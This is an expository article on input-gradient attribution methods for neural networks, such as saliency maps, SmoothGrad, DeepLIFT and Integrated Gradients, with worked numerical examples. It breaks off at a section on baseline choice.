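# Input Gradients as Explanations of Prediction Models, and What They Reveal About Feature Interactions

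## Gradients, attributions and interactions: the basic ideas

The input gradient of a trained model is the vector of partial derivatives of one model output with respect to each input feature, evaluated at one input. Each derivative gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Researchers use input gradients to explain single predictions, such as why a classifier labelled a molecule as harmful. They use second derivatives (gradients of gradients) to find features that influence the output jointly rather than separately.

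### A trained model as a function

A trained predictor is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd), the features, and returns one or more numbers. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixel intensities. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes each chemical compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and its model returns the probability that the compound causes mutations. The input gradient depends only on how the output varies with the features, even if the model has millions of internal parameters.

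A function small enough to check by hand can stand in for such a model:

f(x) = 2·x1 + x2·x3

At the input (1, 2, 3), the function f(x) = 2x1 + x2x3 has output 2 + 6 = 8. A partial derivative is the slope of the output along one feature, with the others held fixed. Here ∂f/∂x1 = 2, ∂f/∂x2 = x3 = 3 and ∂f/∂x3 = x2 = 2, so the input gradient is (2, 3, 2). If x2 moves from 2 to 2.01, the output moves from 8 to 8.03. The gradient may differ at other inputs. At (1, 2, 0), for example, the slope along x2 is zero.

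### Computing the gradient by backpropagation

One way to estimate the gradient is to nudge each feature in turn and rerun the model. For a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, that takes 65,537 runs. Backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. Backpropagation is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. In the forward pass, the computer evaluates the model and records the intermediate values. In the backward pass, it starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back through the recorded steps. At each step it multiplies by the local derivative, following the chain rule, and where a value feeds several later steps, it adds their contributions.

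In the small example, the forward phase computes a = 2·x1 = 2, then b = x2·x3 = 6, then the output a + b = 8. The backward phase then computes the derivatives for all three inputs in a single sweep. The output changes one for one with a and b, so its derivative with respect to each is 1. Since a is 2·x1, the derivative for x1 is 2. Since b is x2·x3, the derivative for x2 is the current value of x3, 3, and the derivative for x3 is the current value of x2, 2.

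This procedure takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a multiple that is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. In its benchmark, a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables, computing the formula and its gradient took 1.96 times as long as computing the formula alone, compared with 28.63 times for the nudging method. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives a higher usual multiple of 4 to 5, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) cites a theorem of Baur and Strassen that guarantees a factor of at most 5 for polynomials. None of these multiples grows with the number of features, which makes gradients practical for images and long texts. However, the procedure needs extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the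 backward phase uses them.

Most people know backpropagation as a training method. During training, the algorithm differentiates the model's error with respect to the weights and then adjusts them, while the data stay fixed. To explain a prediction, it instead differentiates an output with respect to the inputs, keeping the weights at their trained values. This doesn't require the correct label or change the model. If we treat the 2 in the example as a weight w, so that f(x) = w·x1 + x2·x3, the derivative with respect to the weight is x1 = 1, and the derivative with respect to the input x1 is w = 2.

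### Logits, softmax and ReLU networks

A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. Two classes with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Anyone computing a gradient explanation therefore has to choose which output to differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues used the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because they were generating images that a network would score highly for a class, and a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. When they tried the probability, the images were less clear. The logit has since become a common choice, though a user who acts on probabilities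 may have good reason to explain those instead.

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, which alternate layers of weighted sums with layers of units that compute max(0, z). Such a unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes, the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The gradient is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the borders. For example, a single unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has the gradient (0, 0) where x1 + x2 is below 1, and (1, 1) where it is above. Every second derivative inside a region is zero, which is a problem for methods that use second derivatives to find interactions.

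### Attributions and baselines

An attribution gives each feature a score meant to express how much that feature contributed to a prediction. Contribution implies a comparison, so most methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Most of the methods it surveys are designed to divide the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline among the features. If the scores add up exactly to this difference, the attribution satisfies completeness.

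In the running example, f is 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 8 at the input, which leaves 8 to distribute. The feature x1 contributes 2, whatever the values of x2 and x3. Raising x2 alone from 0 to 2 adds nothing, and neither does raising x3 alone from 0 to 3, but raising both adds 6. A method has to either split this 6 between x2 and x3 by some rule or attribute it to the pair. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such choices, and that seems right here, since nothing in the function determines the split.

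We cannot answer this question from the input gradient alone. Its entries (2, 3, 2) are slopes at the input, which do not depend on any baseline, and they add up to 7.

### Additive functions, main effects and interactions

A function is additive if it is a sum of functions of one feature each, such as 2·x1 + 5·x2 − x3². In an additive function, the effect of changing a feature from one value to another does not depend on the other features. Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) expresses the same idea in terms of sums. If x_j and x_k do not interact, the function is the sum of one part that leaves out x_j and another that leaves out x_k. The definition extends to larger groups of features. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 contains a three-way interaction because it cannot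 be written as a sum of three functions that each leave out a different feature.

In the running example, x2 and x3 interact, and x1 interacts with neither. One more unit of x2 adds 3 to the output when x3 is 3 and nothing when x3 is 0, whereas one more unit of x1 always adds 2. The mixed partial derivative, which is the derivative with respect to one feature and then another, measures this interaction. It is 1 for x2 and x3, and 0 for both pairs that include x1. If a smooth function's mixed derivative for two features is zero everywhere, those features do not interact.

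The main effect of a feature is the part of its effect that does not depend on the other features. With a baseline of zeros, x1 has the main effect 2·x1 and the other two features have none. Main effects depend on the baseline, however. With the baseline (0, 1, 1), the product x2·x3 can be written as 1 + (x2 − 1) + (x3 − 1) + (x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1), so x2 and x3 each have a main effect, in addition to their joint effect. Moving the baseline changes how much of the output is attributed to main effects and how much to the interaction, but it cannot remove the interaction.

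Suppose one drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points and another lowers it by 6. If both together lower it by 16, their effects are additive. If they lower it by 25, the drugs reinforce each other, and if they lower it by only 12, they partly counteract each other. Pharmacologists call the last two outcomes synergy and antagonism, and *Multiple Molecular Mechanisms to Overcome Multidrug Resistance in Cancer* defines both by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

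The sum of the separate effects is not always a sensible baseline, though. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives the example of two drugs that each kill 60% of cells, which cannot kill 120% together. If each drug acts independently, 16% of cells survive both (40% of 40%) and 84% die. The drugs then appear to hinder each other when effects are measured as percentages killed, but their effects add exactly when measured as the logarithm of the surviving fraction.

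In classifiers, whether two features interact can also depend on which output is examined. If the logit is x1 + x2 and the only rival class has a logit of 0, raising x1 from 0 to 2 while x2 is 0 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Then raising x2 from 0 to 2 increases it only from 0.88 to 0.98. The features are additive in the logit but interact in the probability, so a claim that two features interact is incomplete unless the output is specified.

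### Interactions in the model and in the world

All these definitions apply to the trained function, which may differ from the process that generated the data. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks. They call these interactions spurious and trace them mainly to features that are strongly correlated in the training data. Suppose that x1 and x2 are almost equal in every training example and that the outcome depends on x1² alone. A model that has learned x1·x2 will predict almost as well as the true function, but its mixed derivative is 1, while that of the true function is 0. A derivative test will correctly detect this interaction in the model, but the result doesn't show that the interaction exists in the process that generated the data.

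To guard against this, Friedman and Popescu compare a model's interactions with those that would arise by chance. They fit a model without interactions, create artificial data sets by adding its errors back to its predictions in random order, and train a new model on each. They count an interaction as evidence only if it is clearly stronger than those in the new models, but concede that correlated features can still mislead. A model can also miss real interactions if it is too simple to represent them. In a simulation they designed to include interactions, a model restricted to main effects had a relative prediction error of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for one that allowed interactions.

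Gradients also don't necessarily describe causal effects. A model trained on hospital records might predict worse outcomes for patients who take two drugs together simply because doctors give both to the sickest patients. Sarpong and Commey therefore separate attribution from causal analysis. A gradient describes how the model's output changes when its input changes. It describes the effect of treating a patient differently only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

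### Where the ideas come from

The study of interactions and the use of gradients as explanations began separately. In 2008 Friedman and Popescu defined two numeric features as interacting when the square of the model's mixed partial derivative, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. Their models consisted largely of if-then rules, which are step functions with no useful derivatives, so in practice they measured interactions from averaged predictions. A year later Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single prediction. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. They considered the idea close to sensitivity analysis in statistics, which studies how removing a data point changes an estimate, but they moved the point slightly instead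 of removing it. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep networks, computing a map of influential pixels from one backward pass through an image classifier. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique.

The two lines of work met when researchers began to examine how attributions change. In genomics, a method called Deep Feature Interaction Maps altered one feature and recorded the change in another's attribution. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) generalized this idea in *Explaining Explanations*. They observed that an attribution computed from gradients is itself a differentiable function of the input, so the same attribution method can be applied to it. The result is a score for how much feature j affected the importance of feature i, based on the mixed second derivatives that Friedman and Popescu had used to define an interaction.

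## Explaining a prediction by the gradient at one point

The simplest gradient explanation uses the input gradient at the input whose prediction needs explaining. The user chooses an output, such as the logit of the predicted class, runs the model on the input and backpropagates from that output to the features. The user then reads the signs of the gradient entries or ranks the features by the entries' absolute values. In the running example, where the gradient is (2, 3, 2), a small increase in any feature raises the output, and x2 has the largest effect per unit.

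### Saliency maps

For an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel and colour channel. A saliency map displays these entries as a picture of the same size, in which brighter pixels have larger derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by analogy with a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but close to a given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the entries of the input gradient.

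For a greyscale image, the map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets the value 0.5. The map does not show which channel mattered, or that less green would raise the score.

They also tested whether the maps locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's, and a segmentation algorithm used these colours to outline the object. This procedure had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner. They had trained the network only on class labels, without object positions, so the gradient carries some information about where the object is. However,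 the segmentation algorithm also contributed to this result, and they added it because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

Researchers still use plain saliency maps as a baseline. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them and other baselines with methods that mask image regions and search for the set that best preserves the prediction. The search methods scored much higher, but they need far more computation. A greedy search over 64 regions takes about 4,080 model runs, while a saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass. The comparison somewhat favours search, because the score measures how well the selected regions restore the prediction, which is also what the search optimises.

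### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In the running example this gives (2·1, 3·2, 2·3) = (2, 6, 6).

The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. Gradient times input estimates a feature's contribution by calculating how much the output would fall if the feature were set to 0 and its slope stayed constant. In the running example, this estimate is exact when only one feature changes. For instance, setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 6, from 8 to 2. The two measures rank the features differently, since x2 has a steeper slope than x3 but the same contribution. Users need the slopes to predict the effect of small adjustments and the contributions to explain why the output is 8 rather than 0. However, the contributions add up to 14 because x2 and x3 are each credited with their whole product.

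Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. A feature whose value is zero therefore scores zero, however large its gradient. For example, if black pixels have the value 0, a black pupil scores zero even if the classifier relies on it to recognise an eye. Using another baseline means multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and that baseline.

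Gradient times input satisfies completeness for linear functions and for ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added to each weighted sum). Sarpong and Commey write that it does so only for linear functions, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the inputs doubles the output. For example, max(0, x1 + x2) at (1, 2) has the gradient (1, 1), so its scores are 1 and 2, which add up to the output of 3.

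### Units of measurement

Suppose x2 in the running example is a length in metres. If we measure it in centimetres, its value becomes 200 and the model becomes 2·x1 + (x2/100)·x3. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient is now (2, 0.03, 2), so x2 drops from first to last in the ranking. By the chain rule, a change of unit that multiplies a feature's value by k divides its derivative by k. A ranking by raw derivatives is therefore meaningful only if the features share a unit or if one unit of each is a comparable change. For tabular data, analysts can multiply each derivative by its feature's standard deviation to estimate the effect of a typical change in that feature.

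Gradient times input does not depend on the size of the unit, since 200 times 0.03 is still 6, but it does depend on the scale's zero point. A temperature of 20 °C is 293 kelvin, and the slope per degree is the same on both scales, so the score is almost 15 times larger in kelvin.

The problem is milder for images because pixels usually share a scale. But many image pipelines divide the colour channels by different constants before passing them to the network. The channel with the largest derivative can then depend on whether the user differentiates with respect to the raw or the rescaled pixels.

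### Logit, probability or loss

The choice of output can change the ranking as well as the size of the derivatives. If S_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability, the chain rule gives

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

The sum over all classes is the average slope of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. A feature that raises every logit at the same rate therefore has no effect on the probability.

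Suppose the running example is the logit of class A, and a second class B has the logit 3·x2. At (1, 2, 3) the logits are 8 and 6, so the probability of A is 0.88. Training reduces the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

| Output | Value at (1, 2, 3) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 8 | (2, 3, 2) |
| Probability of A | 0.88 | (0.21, 0, 0.21) |
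| Loss if A is correct | 0.13 | (−0.24, 0, −0.24) |
| Loss if B is correct | 2.13 | (1.76, 0, 1.76) |

The feature x2 has the steepest slope for the logit but zero slope for the probability, because it raises both logits at the same rate, 3. If A is correct, the loss gradient has negative signs, since a feature that supports the right answer reduces the loss. If B is correct, the signs are positive and the entries are about seven times larger, even though the input and prediction are unchanged. A loss gradient needs a label and describes what would change the model's error, so it is poorly suited to explaining the prediction.

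Gradients of probabilities are also hard to compare between inputs. With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability p is p·(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between its logit and the other class's. This factor is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If B had a fixed logit of 0, the probability of A would be 0.9997 and its gradient about (0.0007, 0.0010, 0.0007). The features would rank in the same order as they do for the logit, but every value would be about 3,000 times smaller.

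Shrikumar and colleagues recommend logits for a similar reason. In their example, two features add up to a logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0). At (50, 0), the first feature contributes 0.5, the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. At (100, 100), it contributes only half as much, 0.25, even though it adds twice as much to the logit. When there are several classes, they take each feature's contribution to a logit and subtract its average contribution to all the logits. Applied to the gradients in the example above, this adjustment turns (2, 3, 2) into (1, 0, 1), which removes the shared effect of x2.

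### Saturation

Consider f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off. The output increases from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The slope is 5·exp(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input at x = 1 is therefore 0.034, about 3% of the increase in output.

This is called saturation. The output is nearly flat at the input, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature matters. The gradient is correct, because a slightly larger x would hardly change the output, but it is a mistake to read it as the contribution of x. Path-based methods avoid this mistake by using the average slope between the baseline and the input, which is 0.993 here.

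Saturation can also hide several features at once. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network equivalent to y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (0, 0) its output is 0, and either feature alone can raise it to 1. At (1, 1) the output is still 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal their effect either, because the output stays at 1 until both are removed. The two features interact, since x1 affects the output when x2 is 0 but not when x2 is 1. A text classifier might behave this way if a review contains both "excellent" and "superb" and either word is enough for a positive label.

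A feature that the model ignores always has a gradient of zero, but so can a feature it uses. Differentiating the logit removes the saturation from the softmax, but not saturation inside the network.

### Shattered gradients

Gradients can also mislead when they change quickly from one input to the next. The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 as x moves by about 0.003. The slope is negative at many inputs, even though the output rises with x over longer distances.

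Deep ReLU networks can behave similarly. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, and so can the number of borders where the gradient jumps. Even a single unit can cause a large jump in the scores. For max(0, x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, while the output stays close to 0.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly gradients vary with the input. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random starting weights, then computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the slope at one input was almost no help in predicting the slope at the next.

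They also derived how quickly the similarity disappears with depth. The gradient of a ReLU network is the sum, over all paths from input to output whose units are all active, of the product of the weights along each path. The derivation assumes that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. A unit that is active for one input is then active for the other half the time, so each layer halves the share of paths that the two gradients have in common. After L layers, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

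Residual networks lose this similarity more slowly. Their skip connections add the input of a layer to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLU units. Balduzzi and colleagues found that with skip connections alone, the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still shrinks exponentially and is about 0.06 for ten layers. Combining skip connections with batch normalization, which rescales the values entering each layer, helps more, and the correlation then falls roughly as 1/√L. In an ordinary network of 100 layers, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. For a residual network of that depth with batch normalization, their formula predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies what each layer adds by 0.1.

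Experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were consistent with this. The gradients for different images lost their shared structure as ordinary networks became deeper, but kept it in a 50-layer residual network.

These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network learns. They wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, so their formulas can't be used to work out how noisy a trained classifier's saliency maps are. But other evidence suggests that the problem remains after training. Sarpong and Commey, citing earlier tests, conclude that raw gradients in practice fail even the basic requirement that nearby inputs get similar explanations.

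### Rules that alter the backward pass

Some methods keep the efficient backward pass but change the rule it applies at each unit. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU unit blocks the derivative unless the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative values that arrive during the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show which parts of an image activate a unit deep in a network, and it produced sharper pictures than the ordinary gradient.

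They noted that the result is not a true gradient. For a positive x, the functions max(0, x) and 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x) are identical and have a slope of 1. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first but 2 for the second, because it discards the negative term. Discarding negative values can also make the method miss features that count against a class. Sharpness is not good evidence that a map reflects what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report experiments in which guided backpropagation produced similar-looking maps after researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

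Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which replaces slopes with finite differences. It runs the model on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU unit, its basic rule divides the change in output by the change in input. The backward pass then multiplies these ratios as it would derivatives, and the resulting contributions satisfy completeness.

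In the network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU unit's input falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −1 at the point (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 0.5, whereas the derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Using the ratio in place of the derivative gives each feature a contribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the full increase of 1 in y. For max(0, x − 10) with a baseline of 0, the contribution grows gradually from 0 as x passes 10 instead of jumping.

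One weakness of the basic rule is that, like the gradient, it gives all the credit to the smaller input when a network computes the smaller of two inputs. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and divides the credit equally between the two inputs. Neither rule covers a direct product of two features, so DeepLIFT would need another rule for the term x2·x3 in the running example.

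Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels to make a classifier classify one digit as another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel was best at identifying which pixels to erase. Gradient times input did about as well as a path-based method designed to overcome saturation, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in this data.

In a second test, they trained a network to detect whether simulated DNA sequences contained both of two short patterns. Gradient times input sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less, although both were necessary. DeepLIFT corrected this when they applied RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer. Applying RevealCancel in every layer made the DNA scores noisier. On the digits, however, the basic rule performed worse wherever they tried it. A DeepLIFT user therefore has to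 choose a rule for each layer as well as a baseline, and two reasonable choices can give different scores for the same prediction.

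## Averaging gradients over noise or along a path

The gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, and it can be close to zero for a feature that matters if the model's output has saturated with respect to that feature. SmoothGrad reduces the fluctuations by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients recovers the effect of saturated features by averaging gradients along a line from a baseline to the input.

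### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why saliency maps look speckled. They moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier gave the correct label throughout, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. They reasoned that the average gradient over nearby images should be more meaningful than the gradient at any one of them.

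Their method adds random noise to every feature, computes the gradient at the noisy input, and repeats this n times:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + δ_k)

Each δ_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Every draw requires one forward and one backward pass, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 draws.

With many draws, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model. The blurred output at x is the average of f over noisy inputs, h(x) = E[f(x + δ)]. A small change in x shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

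∇h(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)]

Torop and colleagues credit the proof of this to Wang and colleagues. The result holds for ReLU networks because their output is continuous and a randomly perturbed input almost never lands exactly on a border between regions. It fails for functions that jump, such as a step function. The slope is zero on both sides of the step, so SmoothGrad returns zero even though the blurred step rises smoothly.

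The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) from the discussion of shattered gradients shows the benefit of averaging. Its slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over noise with σ = 0.003 narrows this range to 0.89–1.11, close to the slope of 1 that describes the function over longer distances.

### What the noise width controls

The noise width σ sets the scale of the detail that the blur removes. If σ is too small, the fluctuations remain. If it is too large, the map describes the model's average behaviour over a wide area, and little of it is specific to the input. Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, but found that the best width varied from image to image.

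In high dimensions, this noise moves an image far from the original. As Torop and colleagues note, Gaussian noise in d dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, nearly every noisy copy lies about 58 units from the original, while a black image and a white one are only 388 units apart. Hardly any samples fall close to the image, so the average describes the model on a distant shell around it. Users can also choose different noise widths for different directions, for example to add less noise to features that rarely vary in the training data.

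Some noisy copies also fall outside the valid range of inputs. For a black pixel with the value 0, half of the noisy values are negative. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these samples add extra noise to the map and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it. In its experiment, almost every SmoothGrad map contained this noise, in proportions of up to 12.62%.

Smoothing does little about saturation. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average slope only from 0.034 to 0.038, because most noisy copies are also in the flat part of the curve. Smoothing also does not turn slopes into contributions. In the running example the gradient is (2, x3, x2), so independent noise averages out and SmoothGrad returns (2, 3, 2), the same as the plain gradient.

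### Cleaner maps and better explanations

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. For images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best.

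They acknowledged that this evidence was limited, because there was no correct map to compare with and the speckles might accurately reflect how the network decides.

Display choices also affect how a map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and a map may look almost entirely black unless these values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile. Multiplying the map by the image makes it look sharper, but part of that sharpness may come from the image, because an edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradients contain no edge.

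Training a network on noisy images also gave cleaner maps, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest. But training with noise produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two later methods, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, that also add noise to make the maps less noisy.

### Integrated Gradients

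Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x' to the input x. If the baseline is a black image, the line is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. The score for feature i is its average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance it travels:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(x − x')) dα

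Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In the running example, the point at α is (α, 2α, 3α) and the gradient there is (2, 3α, 2α). Since α averages 1/2, the average gradient is (2, 1.5, 1). Multiplying by the distances 1, 2 and 3 gives the scores (2, 3, 3), which add up to 8. Gradient times input gave (2, 6, 6) because it counts the product x2·x3 twice, whereas Integrated Gradients splits it evenly between x2 and x3.

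The scores always satisfy completeness, and the chain rule shows why. Let g(α) be the model's output at the fraction α along the line, so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x). As α increases, feature i changes at the rate x_i − x'_i, so the output changes at the rate

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores, so the scores add up to this difference. The argument also works for ReLU networks, because isolated jumps in the gradient do not affect an integral. It needs more care if the line runs along a border between regions, where the gradient is undefined.

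Completeness solves the saturation problem for a single feature. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, x receives 0.993 instead of 0.034. When two features saturate together, as in y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) for the first half of the line and (0, 0) for the second, so each feature receives 0.5, the same as with DeepLIFT.

### The axioms and the choice of path

Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to test attributions by experiment, because a strange result might come from the model, the attribution method or the way the test altered the data. They argued instead from axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have.

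*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. This follows from completeness, since the other features score zero and the whole difference must go to the one that changed. The plain gradient fails sensitivity whenever the function is flat at the input. A second axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

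*Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) notes that this is useful for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same scores, even if their layers differ. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad satisfies it too. Guided backpropagation does not, as the example of max(0, x) showed. DeepLIFT also fails, because its ratios of finite changes do not in general obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function but get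 different DeepLIFT scores at the input (3, 1).

Integrated Gradients also avoids the dependence on units and zero points found in gradient times input. If an analyst converts both a temperature and its baseline from Celsius to kelvin, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the score.

These properties do not determine the path. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy completeness, and different paths can give different scores. In the running example, suppose we raise x1, then x2, then x3. Raising x2 adds nothing while x3 is 0, and raising x3 then adds 6, so the scores are (2, 0, 6). Raising x3 before x2 gives (2, 6, 0).

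Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that always ensures this, but an average over several paths can ensure it too. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over every order in which the features can be changed one at a time from baseline to input. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives x1 the full credit of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one or the other "somewhat subjective".

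Economists already had the Integrated Gradients formula, called the Aumann–Shapley method, for dividing a project's cost among participants with different demands. Sarpong and Commey caution that every proof that singles out Integrated Gradients restricts the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms rule out some bad methods, but they can't show that the straight line is the right comparison for a particular model.

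### Computing the scores

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x' + (k/m)·(x − x')), for k = 1 to m

1. Choose the output to explain and a baseline.
2. Create m inputs at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient at each of them and take the mean.
4. Multiply each entry by the difference between the input and the baseline.
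5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x'). If the gap is too large, increase m.

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5%, but up to 1,000 for a translation model. In the running example, ten steps give (2, 3.3, 3.3), which adds up to 8.6 instead of 8, and 100 steps give a total of 8.06. The error can be larger for curved functions such as 1 − exp(−5x), where ten steps give 0.766, which is 23% too low, and 50 steps give only 0.944. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end gives 0.983 with ten steps.

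The check in step 5 can miss errors that cancel. For exp(−5·x2) − exp(−5·x1) at (1, 1), the correct scores are 0.993 and −0.993. Ten steps give 0.766 and −0.766, which also add up to the correct total of 0. Passing the check also doesn't show that the baseline or the path was a sensible choice, because every path passes if the steps are small enough.

Researchers have used the scores to find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that classified questions by the type of answer expected, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contribute identically.

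### Which baseline?

A score describes the difference between the input and one particular baseline. The running example gives very different answers for three baselines:

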